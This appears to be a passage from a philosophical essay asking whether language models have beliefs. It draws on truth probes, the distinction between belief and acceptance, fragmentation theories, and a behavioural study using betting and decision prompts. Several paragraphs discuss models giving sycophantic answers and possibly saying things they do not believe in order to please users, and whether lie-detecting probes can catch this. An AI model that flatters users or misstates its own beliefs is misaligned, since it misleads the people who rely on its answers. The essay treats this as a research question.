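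The same study altered activations to give models a belief directly. In two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen contrary observations undid the change, but neutral text of the same length did not. Altering activations can therefore give a model the content of a belief without the firmness that evidence would have given it. Researchers who test the use criterion this way should expect the effect to fade sooner than that of a real belief.

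### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede object that none of this probing can separate belief from acceptance. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they hold that beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas what we accept also depends on the practical stakes. *Goal-oriented Dialog as a Collaborative Subordinated Activity involving Collective Acceptance* (2008) adopts the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's account, in which acceptance is voluntary and aims at usefulness, so we can accept something we believe to be false. A false belief, by contrast, is defective simply because it is false, which is not so for something we merely imagine (*Are language models rational?*, 2024).

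The objection is sound for ordinary truth probes, and it is another identification problem. Belief and acceptance differ only for uncertain claims, but researchers train these probes on settled facts. A sensible model would both believe and accept that Paris is in France, whatever the stakes, so the labels for the two states are the same, and training a probe on them can't show which state it tracks.

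The test that Friedman and Duede propose, varying the evidence and the stakes, therefore needs uncertain claims. Suppose a prompt gives a bus's record of punctuality and asks whether a passenger should rely on it or pay for a taxi. Let p be the probability that the bus is on time, G the gain from relying on it if it is, and L the loss if it is late. Relying on the bus makes sense when

pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L/(G + L).

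Let G be 1. If the passenger is meeting a friend for coffee, L might also be 1, and the threshold is 0.5. If the passenger has a flight to catch, L might be 99, and the threshold is 0.99.

| Days on time | Purpose of the trip | A belief reading | Accept that the bus will be on time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 of 1,000 | Coffee | 0.9 | Yes |
| 900 of 1,000 | Flight | 0.9 | No |
| 999 of 1,000 | Coffee | 0.999 | Yes |
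| 999 of 1,000 | Flight | 0.999 | Yes |

The passenger's plans have no effect on the bus, so a reading of belief should depend only on the record. A reading of acceptance should drop only in the second row. Researchers would have to fix the probe in advance and use settled facts to check that it still works in prompts about flights and coffee.

Researchers could then alter the state. Lowering a belief from 0.9 to 0.7 should make the model less confident about the bus but leave its advice to the coffee drinker unchanged, because 0.7 is still above the threshold. Raising the belief from 0.9 to 0.999 should change its advice to the passenger with the flight. If the state were an acceptance, switching it off should change the advice to the coffee drinker too.

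The experiment assumes that the model weighs gains and losses sensibly. Researchers could check this from the model's advice before they alter anything. The results would also be harder to interpret if the model's beliefs were fragmented, with different ones active in different contexts, because a reading that changed with the passenger's plans might then still reflect a belief.

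## Does having beliefs require a single internal variable?

Suppose researchers found that one internal state in a model marks truth for geography and another marks it for arithmetic, and ruled out a shared variable at every layer. The model might still answer questions on both subjects sensibly. Whether it would have beliefs depends on what a belief is.

Philosophers agree that a belief is, roughly, the attitude we have when we take something to be true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). They disagree about whether taking something to be true means having a certain internal state or behaving in certain ways.

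### Beliefs as inner states

Representationalists hold that a believer needs an inner state with the right content. In Fodor's example, to think that Marvin is melancholy, one has to stand in some relation to a representation whose content is that Marvin is melancholy. For belief, this relation is usually understood as a role in which the representation is available for drawing conclusions and, together with the believer's desires, guides action. Philosophers often picture this as a "belief box" in the head, whose contents all count as believed.

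The belief box stands for a role, and states in different formats can play the same role. Suppose one branch of a company records that an invoice is settled by stamping it, and another does so by moving it to a green folder. If staff send no reminders about either kind, both kinds count as settled, although no single mark identifies them. An auditor who had learned to look for the stamp would misread the second branch's files. Similarly, a truth probe that works on geography and fails on arithmetic could be detecting only one of the formats the model uses.

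Representationalism therefore seems to need many states that each play the role of belief, but no common marker of truth. It still limits how separate the states can be. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Fodor also required inner representations to affect behaviour in ways that match ordinary reasoning, and ordinary reasoning combines beliefs about different subjects. Someone who believes that a shop closes at six and that the walk takes 20 minutes will set off by 5:40. If a model's states for geography could never combine with its states for arithmetic, each would play only part of the role of belief.

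A model could combine two beliefs without storing them in a common format, because a later component could read both. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research that traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, and found that it answers some questions by combining facts it stores separately. The research doesn't show whether or how the model marks those facts as true.

There is still a reason to expect some kind of marker of belief. A model that reads "Paris is in Japan" has to represent Paris as being in Japan, at least briefly, without believing it. Chalmers notes more generally that knowing which proposition is active inside a system is not enough, because the system might treat it as a fact, a goal or a supposition, with very different results. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether a believer needs to systematically tag sentences as true or false.

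The example of Paris shows that a model needs some way to separate what it believes from what it merely considers, but not that it needs the same way in every domain. A shared marker would be simpler, because with several markers, a habit such as not repeating false claims would need a separate version for each. This makes a shared marker more likely, but it doesn't make one necessary for having beliefs.

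The lack of a shared marker would mostly be a problem for people trying to read the model's beliefs. Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term goal, in which a system records all of a model's most relevant beliefs, goals and similar attitudes over time. One decoder could supply the beliefs if they shared a marker, but if each domain had its own, the logger would need many decoders and a way to tell which one applies. Chalmers also expects researchers to refine categories such as belief when they apply them to AI. If a model's arithmetical and conversational states played different roles, it might be better to describe them as two new attitudes than as one attitude with two encodings.

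### Beliefs as patterns of behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour and the behaviour is complex enough. Goldstein and Levinstein count Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett as interpretationists. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker similarly defined believing P as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. On this definition, which doesn't mention an inner variable, finding that a model lacks one would not show that it lacks beliefs.

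Dispositionalists reach the same conclusion for a slightly different reason. Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends dispositionalism in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), holds that believing something consists in having a pattern of dispositions to act, think and feel. He considers representationalism probably the dominant view in recent academic philosophy, but objects that it "overcommits on cognitive architecture" (quoted in Downes 2025). Requiring dispositions to feel could exclude language models regardless of what probes show, because the models may feel nothing. Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel has proposed a modified notion, "belief\*", to set aside the question of whether they feel anything.

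On both accounts, the important question is whether the model's behaviour is coherent. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs, because a small change in the prompt can greatly change the model's behaviour. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the model might have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

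To show that a model's beliefs stayed the same while its answers changed, the second reply needs evidence of the beliefs that doesn't come from the answers. Without such evidence, any inconsistency could pass as a lie. Truth probes were supposed to provide this evidence, so whether they transfer matters to anyone who relies on this reply.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to settle on a representationalist account than on an interpretationist one, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model but have limited evidence about its behaviour. But instability is a problem for representationalists too, because a state that guides the output under one prompt and has no effect under another may not be playing the role of belief.

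### Several belief states in one believer

People are inconsistent too, and some philosophers explain this by dividing a person's beliefs into fragments. In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis recalls once thinking that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He didn't believe all three together, because his beliefs about the street and the railway were in separate fragments, and "different fragments came into action in different situations". On this account, a person believes whatever is true according to at least one fragment, but may not believe conclusions that combine premises from different fragments.

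In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) describe a divided believer using an access table, which lists the information available under each condition. One of their tables is for a witness to a crime.

| Condition | What the witness has access to |
|---|---|
| Picking the culprit out of a line-up | The culprit had a thin, bearded face |
| Helping a police artist draw the culprit | The culprit had a fat, beardless face |

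To predict what this witness will do, we have to describe the picks and the drawing separately. If we say only that the witness believes the culprit had a beard, we get the drawing wrong. If we say the witness is unsure, we get both wrong, because the witness is confident each time. Saying that the witness believes both that the culprit had a beard and that he didn't is also not enough, because it fits a second witness who picks beardless men and helps to draw bearded ones.

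Elga and Rayo imagine a man called Jack who remembers where Beatrice Ogden lives when he hears her name, but can't produce her name when asked who lives in apartment 23-H. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a similar failure in language models, the "reversal curse", in which a model that can handle "A is B" fails with "B is A".

In a later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo give each condition its own assignment of probabilities. Simplified, a believer in condition c should choose the action a that maximises

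Σ Pr_c(w) · U(a, w),

where the sum runs over the ways w the world might be, Pr_c(w) is the probability of w in that condition, and U(a, w) is the value of doing a if the world is that way. In an undivided believer, Pr_c is the same for every c.

Fragmentation could explain one failed transfer. Ying and colleagues trained probes on plain true and false statements, but the probes reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. Suppose the model can access its own answer when someone asks plainly, but only the expert's answer once an expert has given an opinion. It would then believe both its honest and its sycophantic answers when it gave them. A probe that measured its beliefs correctly would score both kinds of answer alike, giving an AUROC near 0.5, and the mistake would be labeling the sycophantic answers as lies.

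A specialised probe separated the sycophantic answers from the honest ones, so the activations contained some trace of the difference. Lying would be the better description if the model could still use its original answer in that conversation, for example in a calculation that depended on it, and fragmentation would be better if it couldn't.

In this explanation, a single truth direction works throughout and only what is believed changes. Whether a believer's beliefs are divided is a separate question from whether the way it encodes them is divided.

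| | One encoding | Several encodings |
|---|---|---|
| The same view of each claim in every context | Probes can transfer | Probes fail to transfer, but the beliefs are consistent |
| Different views of one claim in different contexts | Probes can transfer and will give conflicting readings | Probes fail to transfer, and the beliefs conflict |

A truth probe's failure to transfer between geography and arithmetic is poor evidence of fragmentation in Lewis's sense, because the two subjects share no claim that the fragments could disagree about. Elga and Rayo also deny that the rows of an access table must correspond to separate parts of the believer's mind.

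Better evidence of fragmented beliefs would be a failure to combine premises. A model might know the capitals of Australia and Peru and be able to count letters, yet be unable to work out which capital has the longer name. Questions with more steps are harder anyway, so researchers would need to compare these questions with ones that have as many steps but stay within one subject. If the model had trouble only when the subjects were mixed, separate fragments would be a plausible cause.

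Friedman and Duede find it difficult to see how probes could reveal fragmented beliefs, because each context might bring out a different one. They are right if researchers use a probe in only one context. Researchers could also probe the same claim in many contexts, but they would first have to show that the probe reads the model the same way in each. Otherwise, a model that encoded one belief differently across contexts would appear to have fragmented beliefs.

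### What fragmentation can't explain

With enough fragments, one could explain any pattern of behaviour or of probe failures. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that the fragmentation account is therefore empty. Its basic law would be that someone who believes p will act as if p is true whenever the fragment containing p is active. If a fragment is active just when it guides behaviour, the law reduces to the claim that people act as if p is true whenever they act as if p is true. We could add the conditions under which people rely on each belief, but Norby thinks those conditions would then explain the behaviour without the fragments.

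On a weaker law, someone who believes p acts as if p in at least some circumstances. But as Norby points out, this is also true of someone who merely accepts p, for instance to keep a conversation moving.

Language models may offer a way around the first objection. Norby observes that psychologists sometimes find that a piece of knowledge is active but has no effect on behaviour, so they must be able to detect it without relying on behaviour. Researchers could do the same with a model by checking which internal state is present before they look at the answer. The claim that the model answers as if p when this state is present could then turn out to be false. This approach goes beyond Elga and Rayo's account, which is neutral about mechanisms, but it gives the claim about fragments some content.

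As a safeguard, Elga and Rayo want the conditions in an access table to be fine enough to account for as much of the believer's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. To see why the conditions shouldn't be too fine, suppose we train a probe in each of ten domains and test it in the other nine, which gives 90 tests. A theory with ten fragments, one for each domain, is compatible with failure in all 90 tests and makes no prediction about an eleventh domain.

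Suppose a theory has two fragments covering five domains each, with a shared encoding inside each fragment and separate encodings across them. It predicts 40 successes and 50 failures when probes trained on one domain are tested on another. If it also specifies which fragment an eleventh domain belongs to, it makes predictions for that domain too. A few unexpected failures within a fragment would count against the theory, unless its defenders added another fragment for each one.

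### One number for sixteen answers

Another way to look for divided beliefs is to see how many numbers we need to predict a model's behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tried this with nine models and three settings:

- deciding whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease
- judging whether a player is secretly a werewolf in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles
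- predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment will have the higher average outcome

The experiment used 500 cases in each setting and 16 prompts for each case. Three prompts asked how likely something was, such as whether the patient had the disease. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these asked for a plain choice, and the other 12 presented each of four probability thresholds in three ways: stated directly, as how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other, or as a bet.

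Suppose a bet wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. Like relying on the bus, accepting the bet makes sense when a probability is above a threshold. Here, the probability of disease, z, must be above 1/(r + 1).

A model that gave a patient a 15% chance of having the disease should respond to the four bets as follows.

| Points to win | Threshold | Expected gain if z = 0.15 | Response |
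|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 2.00 | Accept |
| 9 | 10% | 0.50 | Accept |
| 4 | 20% | −0.25 | Decline |
| 2 | 33.3% | −0.55 | Decline |

Someone who saw only these four responses could infer that z is between 0.10 and 0.20. They could then predict roughly what probability the model would report, and what it would decide if the prompt described costs instead of bets. If the model instead reported 0.6, no single z would fit all its answers.

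Real answers are noisy, so Smolin and Wilder used a statistical model in which the log odds of a "yes" to decision j are

α_j + β_j · log[z / (1 − z)], with β_j > 0.

The formula makes a "yes" more likely as z rises. This restriction matters because, as they point out, a single real number could encode any behaviour if the rule for reading it were flexible enough. They estimated α_j and β_j from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

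Smolin and Wilder measured the predictions' success with a concordance index, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values. The index was about 0.8 to 0.95 for the highly capable models, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored lower. The researchers could still predict the strongest models' answers after leaving a whole setting, or one way of presenting the decision, out of the fitting. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one barely changed the predictions.

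Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model can still have a degree of belief behind its answers, but convert it into a decision on a different scale for each wording. Similarly, a truth probe can have the right direction but a misplaced cut-off.

For the most capable models, this is good evidence against one kind of fragmentation, in which a model, like the witness, has one estimate for betting and another for reporting probabilities. Describing such a model should have required the second number. But all the prompts asked openly for a judgement, even the Werewolf prompts that put the model in a player's position. None asked it to answer insincerely or in someone else's voice, so the study doesn't cover the contexts where truth probes did worst.

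The models were also prompted to reason before answering. A model could therefore have worked out a new estimate in writing each time, and its answers would agree because it started from the same facts and reasoned in a similar way. This is no objection to an interpretationist, but the 16 answers needn't depend on one stored estimate.

Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per setting, then collected five probability reports after each piece. Typically, about half the variation in the reports on a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers that followed another, though usually less well. This supports a mild version of the idea that each conversation has its own believer. Conversations with the same model seem to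 start from similar beliefs and can then diverge.

None of this shows that the model has one truth direction. Smolin and Wilder infer a new value of z for every case, and each value concerns only one proposition. A model could have one internal state for the probability of kidney disease and another, at right angles to it, for the probability that a player is a werewolf. If each state controlled all 16 answers in its own setting, a single z per case would predict the model's behaviour very well, but a probe trained on the first state would still perform at chance on the second.

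The successful predictions in new settings show that the model turns probabilities into decisions in a similar way in each setting, for example by accepting a nine-to-one bet when the probability is above 10%. The model could use the same rule for patients and werewolves even if it stores the two probabilities differently. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state. They see their method as a way to specify the behaviour, so that researchers could then look for its internal causes.

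### A uniform direction that behaviour ignores

Conversely, a direction could separate true from false in every domain and have no effect on what the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, to explain how a probe can find such a direction. Probes could classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of only 1.7%. In principle, a probe that had learned the rules of the game could do this even if the activations recorded only the moves and not the board. To test for this, the researchers edited the activations, and the model's next moves changed as they would have if the board had changed.

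Suppose a truth direction failed that kind of test everywhere. The model says that bats are blind, gives advice on that basis and bets on it. A number inside the model correctly marks the claim as false, but no later layer uses it. An interpretationist would conclude from the model's behaviour that it believes bats are blind. A representationalist would look for the belief in whatever state produced the advice and the bets, and would also deny that the unused number was a belief. Friedman and Duede remark that a model would be very different from us if it had a whole direction for truth that went unused or mattered only in a few cases.

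Representationalists and interpretationists can therefore agree that a uniform direction is not enough for belief, and neither has to treat it as necessary. Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity for a more practical purpose, which is to find a representation that people can measure in new domains.

An unused direction could still help check facts, since it would flag the claim about bats as false. But it would be a poor lie detector, because the model would be repeating what its other states led it to treat as true. The conflict between the direction and the output would therefore suggest a mistake rather than deception.
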